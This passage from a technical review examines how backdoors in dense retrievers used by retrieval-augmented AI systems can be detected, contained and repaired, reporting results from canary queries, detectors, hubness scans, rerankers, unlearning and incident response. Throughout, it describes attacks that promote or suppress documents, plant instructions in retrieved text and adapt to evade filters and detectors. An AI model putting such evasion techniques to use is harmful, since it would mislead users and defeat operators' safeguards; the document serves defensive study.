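| Grammatical errors | Add each of the 27 types that Long and colleagues studied | Honest retrievers may also handle errors badly |
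| A topic | Write questions for every subject the system covers | A narrow topic is easy to overlook |
| A list of particular questions | Try questions that an attacker might care about | The tester has to guess the questions |

When a backdoor targets particular questions, a tester need not guess their exact wording. Dai and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each target question in five ways, and the planted text still reached the top five results more than 99% of the time.

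However, canaries run over a clean test collection would miss this attack. Because the attack moves the planted text's embedding and not the query's, the target questions return normal results until someone adds that text to the corpus. A retriever could pass every canary before deployment and fail later, so the tester would have to rerun the canaries as the corpus grows.

### Comparing rankings with a trusted earlier model

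Suppose a developer trusts the original bge-m3 and wants to use a version adapted for legal documents. They could encode the same test collection with both models, run the same queries, and look at where the results differ. This doesn't require known correct answers, so the developer can use thousands of real queries instead of writing canaries.

Honest fine-tuning is also meant to change rankings, so the amount of change is weak evidence of tampering. The pattern of change may be more informative.

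For example, suppose the developer compares the top five results for 1,000 queries before and after training. Honest training replaces two of the five on average, and all five for 30 queries. The model also has a backdoor, whose trigger word occurs in 0.8% of queries. It replaces all five results for another eight queries, which contain that word. The average number of shared results falls only from 3 to 2.98. But eight of the 38 queries whose results changed completely contain the same word, and only about 0.3 would be expected by chance. Even if the developer checked 10,000 words, a coincidence that large would be very unlikely.

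The word would still need an explanation. If the model had learned from court judgments, many queries containing "appeal" might change for good reason, but a word unrelated to law would be suspicious. A backdoor triggered by a legal topic would be much harder to tell from legitimate specialisation. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on backdoored retrievers, so its error rate is unknown.

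This test also requires a reference model without the same backdoor. For an adapted model, the model it started from can usually serve, but the first release of a new model has no predecessor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, object to detectors that need clean models, because anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. The objection is weaker here, since the developer wants the adapted model because the original handles legal documents less well. It is still a good reason to check whether the improvement is worth the risk.

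### Comparing the weights

A developer who has a reference model can also compare its weights directly with the retriever's. Dai and colleagues tested one such comparison. A weight matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Earlier work had found that backdoors in language models can concentrate this stretching in a few directions.

Dai and colleagues assumed that the defender knew which layers they had edited, but checking those layers' singular values still did not reveal the edit. On average, the squares of the four largest singular values made up 9% of the total in the original Contriever, in an honestly fine-tuned version and in the edited one. The squares of the 32 largest made up 20% in all three.

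They also measured how far the edited model's singular values were from those of each of the two honest models, and both distances were tiny. But they don't report the distance between the honest models' singular values, which would show how much difference to expect from ordinary training.

Singular values are a crude summary of a matrix because they leave out which inputs it stretches. One matrix might double the first number in its input and leave the second alone, while another does the reverse. Both have singular values of 2 and 1, but the first turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the second leaves it unchanged. An edit could likewise redirect one query while barely changing the singular values.

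Subtracting one set of weights from the other would keep this information. An edited model might differ from the original in only a few layers, which would be odd if its publisher says they retrained all of it. Honest developers also use methods such as LoRA that change only part of a network, so this finding would justify a closer look but not prove tampering. Dai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

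### Seven detectors on a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues adapted seven backdoor detectors to retrieval and tested them on 1,000 unmodified MuSiQue questions, 30 of which happened to contain the trigger word. Each detector gives every query a suspicion score without knowing the trigger.

Xu and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that a random triggered question gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. At 50%, the score is useless. An AUROC far below 50% is also informative, because it means triggered questions tend to get lower scores than ordinary ones. They therefore report the AUROC's average distance from 50%, which ranges from 0 to 50 points.

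| Detector | What the score measures | Backdoor that suppresses evidence | Backdoor that promotes one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | How far the query lies along the direction in which embeddings vary most | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Top-k instability | How much an added common word changes the results | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation Clustering | Closeness to the smaller of two groups of embeddings | 41.22 | 35.29 |
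| PICCOLO | Similarity between the query's words and a reconstructed trigger | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Neural Cleanse | The same | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| STRIP | How varied the results are after half the query is swapped | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP | How far an added common word moves the embedding | 11.35 | 6.33 |

Spectral Signatures did best, probably because a backdoor that moves many queries in the same direction noticeably increases the variance in that direction. Suppose ordinary embeddings vary equally in 500 directions, with a total variance of 1, so that each direction accounts for 0.002. A backdoor that moves 3% of the queries a distance of 1 in the same direction adds 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029, to the variance in that direction. If only 0.1% of the queries contain the trigger, it adds about 0.001. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and those differences could easily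 hide such a small addition.

Palanisamy and colleagues give "ranking instability" as a typical sign of a manipulated retriever, but top-k instability had an AUROC of only 16% for the backdoor that promoted one document. The results for triggered questions were unusually stable. Adding a word such as "please" changes little if the trigger largely determines where the query goes. A defender who looked only for unstable rankings would have tended to pick out clean questions instead of triggered ones.

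The weak results for RAP and STRIP may partly reflect how Xu and colleagues adapted them. The original RAP trains a perturbation, but their version only inserts fixed words. Their version of STRIP replaces the second half of a question with the second half of another, which removes any trigger there. PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse got similar scores because both entries use the same procedure, so they are not independent evidence. That procedure also needs a clean reference retriever.

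### What the separation scores leave out

These scores measure how well a detector separates two kinds of question in a retriever known to have a backdoor. A developer needs to know whether the retriever has a backdoor at all, and Xu and colleagues state that they did not test this.

Xu and colleagues do not report the detectors' scores on the original, untampered retriever with the same questions. This control is needed because questions that share a word often share a subject, so their embeddings might form a group without any tampering.

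Their smaller test on TriviaQA suggests that this matters. Only eight of the 1,000 questions contained the trigger word. In each run, Spectral Signatures computed its main direction from 128 random questions and scored the other 872. About a third of such samples would contain no triggered question, yet the average separation was 44.29 points. Even if every other run had reached the maximum of 50, the runs whose samples had no triggered question must have averaged about 33. Either the backdoor moves triggered questions so far that they stand out in directions learned from ordinary ones, or questions with this word stand out even without a backdoor.

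A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90% of triggered questions and 5% of ordinary ones. If 30 questions in 1,000 are triggered, it flags about 76, of which 27 are triggered. Someone reading those 76 could probably spot the word that the triggered ones share. If only one question in 1,000 is triggered, the detector flags about 51, and at most one of them is triggered. A rule that flags the highest-scoring 5% of questions will flag 50 in 1,000 even for a retriever that has not been tampered with.

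The measure also favors the detectors because taking the distance from 50 gives equal credit to unusually high and unusually low scores, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not know which to look for. The evidence is narrow, with one trigger word and only 30 triggered questions in the main test. Xu and colleagues repeated most of the measurements 200 times, but always on the same questions, so the repetition doesn't show how the scores would vary with other questions.

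Finally, they found that an attacker can weaken most of these signals while the backdoor keeps working.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Some detectors search for the trigger, an addition to the input that makes the model behave strangely on many different texts. This is hard for text because, as Li and colleagues note, a language model may have 150,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which allows more than three quadrillion three-token sequences. A detector can build the trigger one token at a time, keeping only the best candidates, or it can optimise an embedding that need not correspond to any real word.

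Ordinary words that strongly affect a model's output make the trigger harder still to find. Li and colleagues backdoored a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using a harmless-looking phrase as the trigger. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed reviews towards "positive", the highest-ranked word from the trigger came 830th, behind many words of praise. Their method penalises words whose effect resembles that of genuinely positive reviews, which moved the trigger word to second.

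They then tested detectors on a seven-topic classifier with 40 backdoored models and ten clean ones. The original PICCOLO identified one of the 40, and two other existing detectors wrongly flagged nine and ten of the clean models. The slower version of their own method identified 38 and wrongly flagged one clean model. On an easier task, this version took about 23 hours to check a small model. A faster version took 20 minutes and was nearly as accurate.

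These were all language models used as classifiers. A retriever has no categories, and many ordinary words should move a query far. Adding "Brazil" to a question about coffee exports, for example, should change most of the results. A detector for retrievers would need to find words whose effect is out of proportion to their meaning, which is another reason to compare the model with a trusted one.

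Dai and colleagues argue that trying to reconstruct the trigger would almost certainly fail against their attack, because the attack targets a few specific questions. The argument is sensible, since there is no common trigger to find, but they did not test it.

### AMDET and text encoders

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, the closest thing to an automatic scan of retrievers. AMDET examines the text encoders of models like CLIP, the kind of encoder that Fang and colleagues backdoored for image retrieval.

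AMDET relies on a side effect of backdoor training. An encoder produces a vector for each token before it produces one for the whole text. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger draws most of the network's attention, and the vectors for all the tokens in a text containing the trigger become alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8.

One test is to insert an artificial token embedding into ordinary texts and adjust it until the tokens' vectors become alike, the text's embedding moves away from its normal position, and the output differs from that of a trusted earlier model. If the same artificial embedding has these effects on nearly every text, the encoder may have a backdoor.

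Wang and colleagues also found such embeddings in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which has no known planted backdoor. To distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones, AMDET changes the artificial embedding slightly and checks how the loss changes. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor and a more irregular shape around a natural one.

In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, AMDET on average caught 89% of the backdoored ones, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Each scan took five to six minutes. When run without a trusted earlier model, AMDET caught none of the backdoored encoders.

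False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in AMDET's test, where half of the encoders were backdoored. The results imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean encoders based on CLIP. If one in 1,000 public variants had a backdoor, scanning them all would produce about 130 false alarms for each backdoored variant. The clean encoders were all trained on the same collection of image captions, so the false-alarm rate could differ for models adapted to other languages or professions.

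Wang and colleagues considered only fixed triggers that send every text to the same embedding. Among attacks on text retrievers, a backdoor that uses a word or phrase to promote one document fits this description best. A backdoor activated by a topic has no fixed trigger to reconstruct, and one that suppresses evidence may send queries to many different embeddings. No one has yet published a test of AMDET on a text retriever, although running one on the backdoored models that researchers have already trained would be fairly easy.

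## Can a compromised retriever be contained or repaired?

Tests before deployment will miss some backdoors, so operators also need ways to limit the damage once a tampered model is in use. They can watch for strange results, or compare the retriever's results with those of a system that doesn't share its weights. They can also try to train the backdoor out of the model, but the repairs researchers have tried on retrievers so far have failed.

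### Watching the results in use

One advantage of live traffic over canary queries is that nobody has to guess the trigger if ordinary users type it, because it will be in the logs.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for hubs, documents that appear in the results of unusually many different queries. The scanner compares each document's number of appearances with the median and measures how widely the queries that return it are spread across subjects. When the researchers planted ten hubs among about 5,000 pictures, the scanner ranked nine of them in its ten most suspicious items and all ten in its top 20. Some documents are naturally hubs, but they are usually much weaker. In one image search test in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a planted hub came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries, while the strongest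 natural hub came first for 102.

The backdoor that promotes the Pavia Cathedral passage could leave a similar trace. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and 0.8% contain the trigger, the passage would appear for those 80 questions and, at the 2% rate seen without the trigger, for about 200 others. Very few encyclopedia passages would come up for about 280 unrelated questions a day.

The scanner would need to run real searches to find this. In the tests by Habler and colleagues, half of the sample queries were embeddings of random documents and the rest were averages of document clusters. Such a scan would never run the query encoder, so it would miss an attack that altered only that encoder.

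Scanning all subjects together can also miss a backdoor confined to one topic. In another test, ten planted hubs each dominated a single topic, while 15 harmless hubs appeared across all topics. The harmless hubs filled the top ten places in the scan's ranking. When the scan covered only queries on the targeted topic, it found every planted hub. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks affecting few queries may still escape detection. An edit aimed at one question, like the main attack by Dai and colleagues, affects very few.

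A sudden change in results after a model update is another warning sign, provided the operator has kept earlier results for comparison. The comparison can't help if the first retriever installed was already compromised. It would also miss the attack by Dai and colleagues if the operator checked only on update days, before the planted text enters the index.

The table shows how these signals apply to the three attack goals of Xu and colleagues. All entries except the search-length figures are inferences from how the attacks work.

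| Signal | Suppressing evidence | Promoting one document | Prolonging the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document appears for unrelated questions | Missed if many different passages replace the evidence | Visible for a common trigger word, missed for a few listed questions | Missed if the passages vary |
| Results change after an update | Visible if the log groups questions by word or topic | Same | Same |
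| The agent searches more often | Possible, but not measured | 35–59% more searches on triggered questions | Up to 88% more |

An overall average would hide even the last of these, because so few questions contain the trigger. Limiting the number of searches per question would reduce the computation but would not prevent the wrong answers. When Xu and colleagues tested questions containing the trigger word, they allowed at most three searches, and the agent still lost most of its correct answers on HotpotQA.

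### Keyword search as a second opinion

Keyword search doesn't use the retriever's weights, so a backdoor in those weights can't affect it. Many systems already run keyword search alongside the retriever and merge the results. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that this combination blocked every tested attack that used the retriever's gradients to optimise planted documents. However, those were corpus-poisoning attacks on a retriever without a backdoor.

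Dai and colleagues appear to have published the only test of keyword search as a defense against a tampered retriever, and it offered little protection. They scaled the keyword and dense retriever scores, then added them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The planted instruction still reached the top five results for every question, and adding keyword search lowered the attack's success rate only from 94% to 90%.

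The weights help explain this. A planted text with the highest possible dense score, 1, and no words in common with the question would get a combined score of 0.70. If the right document had a keyword score of 1 and a dense score of 0.6, it would get 0.72 and come first, but the planted text would still be second. Five documents would have to score above 0.70 to push it out of the top five, and even one with a perfect keyword score would need a dense score above 0.57.

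Merging the lists with reciprocal rank fusion might work better. It ignores the scores and uses only positions, typically giving a document 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears on. A document that is first on the dense list and absent from the keyword list gets 1/61, or 0.016, while one that is tenth on both gets 2/70, or 0.029. The edit by Dai and colleagues leaves the question's embedding almost unchanged, so relevant documents should stay high on both lists and outrank the planted text.

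The backdoors trained by Xu and colleagues probably shift the question's embedding, so irrelevant passages could fill the whole dense list. Under the 0.3 and 0.7 weighting, those passages would outrank the best keyword results, which would score little more than 0.3. With reciprocal rank fusion, the two lists would share the top places about equally, and the user would still get two or three keyword results. This comparison is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment, but it suggests that the failure Dai and colleagues found may not occur with every method of combining the lists.

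Keyword search should also help more when the index is clean. *RAGuard* (2026) warns that attackers who expect a combined system would write planted documents to satisfy both searches, but attackers who can't edit the collection can't add matching keywords to its genuine documents.

A keyword retriever could replace the dense retriever altogether, but it would find fewer relevant passages. In *RAGuard*'s tests, the keyword retriever found only 7% of the relevant passages in its top five, while an untampered dense retriever found 28% on Natural Questions. In an emergency, the keyword retriever may still be better than a retriever under someone else's control.

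### Other retrievers and rerankers

A second dense retriever would probably find more than keyword search, but it needs its own index and could have the same backdoor, for example if both retrievers were adapted from a copy of bge-m3 that someone had tampered with. With only two retrievers, the operator also can't tell from a disagreement which one is wrong.

An independent reranker can reject a promoted document that has nothing to do with the question. The closest evidence again comes from corpus poisoning. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a reranker reduced the share of queries with a planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and adding keyword search reduced it to 67.3%. The attacker had written those passages to look relevant, so an unrelated document, such as a page about a cathedral returned for a question about a helicopter, should be much easier to reject.

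A reranker can't restore missing evidence, so it would help more if it received candidates from both the dense retriever and keyword search. A tampered retriever could then still add bad candidates, but it couldn't remove the ones keyword search found. *SilentRetrieval* puts the delay added by reranking at 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dai and colleagues accept that a trusted, independently checked reranker may reduce the damage, but they also showed that attackers can edit rerankers.

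### Why checking the text is not enough

Dai and colleagues tested several other defences. The table gives their results on Natural Questions. An attack counted as successful if the language model gave only the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Planted instruction in the top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% |
| Keyword search added | 100% | 90% |
| Filter for unusual text | 100% | 89% |
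| Self-RAG | 100% | 87% |
| Rewording the question | 99% | 83% |
| InstructRAG | 100% | 79% |
| TrustRAG, after the attacker adapted | 99% | 75% |

Self-RAG and InstructRAG are meant to make language models use retrieved text more carefully. TrustRAG groups the retrieved documents and removes suspicious ones before the language model reads them. It initially held the attack's success rate to about 22%, but rewriting the planted instruction raised the average across three datasets to 72%. Dai and colleagues also told the language models to ignore any instructions in the retrieved text, along with two other precautions, and the attack still succeeded 85% to 91% of the time. Those language models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may resist better.

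The filter for unusual text failed because the planted instruction was in normal English. The instruction's perplexity was 36, compared with 2,818 for a version that an older attack had optimised for an untampered retriever. A genuine document like the cathedral passage is even harder for such a filter to catch, and a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much of the encyclopedia.

Some defences against planted text also depend on the retriever being uncompromised. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes cutting each document into fragments, embedding them with the retriever's own model, and averaging the embeddings so that a few poisoned fragments carry less weight. Every fragment of the cathedral passage is about the cathedral, so the average would stay close to where the backdoor sends the question. *ProGRank* (2026) describes a defence that bases its corrected ranking on the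 retriever's own scores. One version uses a substitute retriever when the real one is unavailable, which might happen to provide an independent check.

Checking whether a passage answers the question makes more sense than checking whether it looks suspicious. A language model could do this and reject the cathedral passage, but it might not reject a withdrawn medical guideline on the right subject. To keep out the guideline, the system would need to record which documents are out of date and exclude them.

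Adding more language models doesn't help if they all read the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines a document filter, a trust-based reranker and a vote among three language models. Against ordinary corpus poisoning, this reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker changed the formatting to get past the filter, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, slightly more than the 56% with no defence. The models sometimes agreed almost completely while nearly all their answers were wrong. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. It needs most of the passages to be sound, so it can't help when a backdoor has replaced them all.

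### Trying to train the backdoor away

Xu and colleagues tried three repairs on backdoored E5 retrievers, using 27,500 clean training pairs:

- **Clean fine-tuning** continues ordinary training, here for 5 to 30 passes over the data (epochs).
- **Pruning** sets the smallest 30% of the weights in certain layers to zero before the same clean training.
- **Overwriting and unlearning** plants a second backdoor with a trigger the defender knows, then trains it away in the hope that the unknown one will disappear with it.

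The table gives F1 scores for the agent's answers. For each repair, it shows the version of the model that did best on triggered questions.

| Model | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that suppresses evidence | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
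| Backdoor that promotes one document | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| After overwriting with mismatched documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| After overwriting with a single document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

None of the repairs raised the triggered scores by even one point, and longer training didn't consistently help. The overwriting experiment appears to have started from the model backdoored to promote the cathedral passage, because its scores match that model's earlier results exactly. If so, nobody has tested clean fine-tuning on that backdoor or overwriting on the one that suppresses evidence.

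Clean training can leave a backdoor in place because it corrects only the errors the model makes on the training data. In the worked example with two documents, the question without the trigger is already close to the right document, so its loss is only 0.007. The same question with the trigger, paired with the right document, would have a loss of 3.56. A loss that large would strongly correct the model, but only if someone includes triggered questions in the training data.

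Likewise, in the simplified encoder, queries without the trigger give no information about how to change the added vector v. In a real network, the weights that produce v also process other queries, so clean training may disturb the backdoor, but nothing directs those changes toward removing it.

This doesn't fully explain the result, because the trigger was a common word. If it was as frequent in the 27,500 clean pairs as in TriviaQA or MuSiQue, between 220 and 825 of them would have contained it. The attacker had also trained on 27,500 clean pairs from the same source. If the two sets were the same, the model had already learned these pairs together with the backdoor, and training on them again would have corrected little. A defender with fresh data might do better.

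The overwriting experiment suggests that a retriever can unlearn a backdoor when the training data contain the trigger and the right documents. On a sample of training pairs, the defender's own backdoor won every comparison after planting and none after unlearning. The original backdoor survived because the defender didn't know its trigger. Xu and colleagues also found that this process can make a surviving backdoor harder to detect, so a weaker signal from the detector after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked.

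If monitoring revealed the trigger, an operator could train the retriever on questions that contain it, paired with the correct documents. Xu and colleagues included such questions in one additional experiment, which also had other training goals. F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions rose from 30.3 to 36.4, but the retriever still returned the target document for 98.8% of them. Longer training might remove the backdoor, but the operator might have found only one of several triggers.

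In their fine-tuning test, Liu and colleagues kept the edited weights fixed and left the 100 target questions out of the training data, so the model was never trained on the right passages for those questions.

### Removing a federated client's contribution

A federation can also use a rollback, because the server can save the shared model after every round. If the server's operator knows when the attack began, they can restore the last version saved before it and repeat the later rounds without the malicious client. With a known trigger and 200 saved versions, the operator can find the round in which the wrong document first came up in about eight tests, by halving the range each time. The attack may have started earlier, though, since a query can move nearly halfway to its target without changing the results.

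Repeating many rounds is slow for a large model. Federated unlearning tries to subtract a client's influence instead. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose a method called FAUN, which starts once the server has identified the malicious clients:

1. The server averages each malicious client's most recent updates to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model.
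2. Using a small clean dataset, it adjusts that direction, within a limit, to make it as harmful as possible.
3. It removes the combined harmful direction from the shared model over a few rounds, while the honest clients keep training.
4. The honest clients then continue alone to restore ordinary accuracy.

One printed formula seems to have the wrong sign and would repeat the malicious change instead of reversing it, but the description makes the intention clear.

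In the main test, six of 20 clients had planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits. FAUN reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5% in 124 seconds, while retraining from scratch reduced it to 0.3% in 406 seconds. Two of the three older unlearning methods tested took longer than retraining. On a small model that sorts news articles by topic, with a rare word as the trigger, FAUN reduced the success rate from 44.2% to 2.7%.

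Zhao and colleagues did not test FAUN on a retriever. It could presumably use a contrastive loss and public pairs of questions and passages, but the server would still have to identify which clients to remove. If it mistook an honest client with specialized data for an attacker, it would erase what the model had learned about that subject. And because FAUN keeps only recent updates, the store might no longer contain any malicious ones if the attacker stopped well before being detected.

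Secure aggregation creates a more basic problem because it hides individual updates from the server, and FAUN needs them. A combined change of 0.5 to a weight could come from one client sending 0.5 or from five clients sending 0.1 each.

Participation records may still help identify the attacker. Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random for each round, and the backdoor grows noticeably in three rounds. Any given innocent client has a one in 1,000 chance of having been picked for all three, so a single attacker would probably stand out. The records don't help in a federation of five where every client takes part in every round, because all five have the same record.

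Rollback works under secure aggregation because it needs only the combined models. But if nobody knows which client was responsible, the same attacker can rejoin the next run. For a small federation like FedE4RAG, which trained for only 25 rounds, retraining after an investigation seems simpler than unlearning. In the meantime, its members could go back to the public BGE-base model, though they would lose about seven correct results in 100.

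### What to do after discovery

The operator should save a copy of the tampered model and the search logs as evidence, then stop using the model. Keyword search can keep a basic service running. The replacement should come from a source that doesn't share the compromised history, which may rule out the previous version from the same publisher. If the trigger is known, the operator should test the replacement with it.

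The next step is to recompute the index with the new model. Recomputing it before the model is replaced would waste the work, because the tampered model would produce the embeddings again. If the attacker altered only the query encoder, restoring the original encoder might be enough, but the operator would have to be sure that the document encoder was untouched. The operator also has to remove any planted documents and clear stored search results and cached answers, since the repaired system may still return them.

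Reviewing past answers comes last because it needs a working retriever for comparison. A service that receives 10,000 questions a day would have 900,000 to review after 90 days. If the trigger is a known word that occurs in 0.8% of them, about 7,200 should be reviewed first. Otherwise, the operator can run all the logged questions through the working retriever and start with those whose results changed most. This is possible only if the service kept the questions and the documents it returned.

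Existing tools for tracing wrong answers may identify the wrong cause when the retriever is compromised. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported. It takes documents in the order the retriever ranks them for that question, checks which groups reproduce the wrong answer, and scores each text partly by its similarity to the question. The paper explicitly excludes attacks on the retriever. In such an attack, RAGOrigin might identify the cathedral passage as the cause, but deleting it would leave the backdoor in place, and the retriever would return the passage's nearest neighbours. If the attack suppressed evidence, there might be no malicious document to find, and the reviewer would have to look for what was missing from the results.
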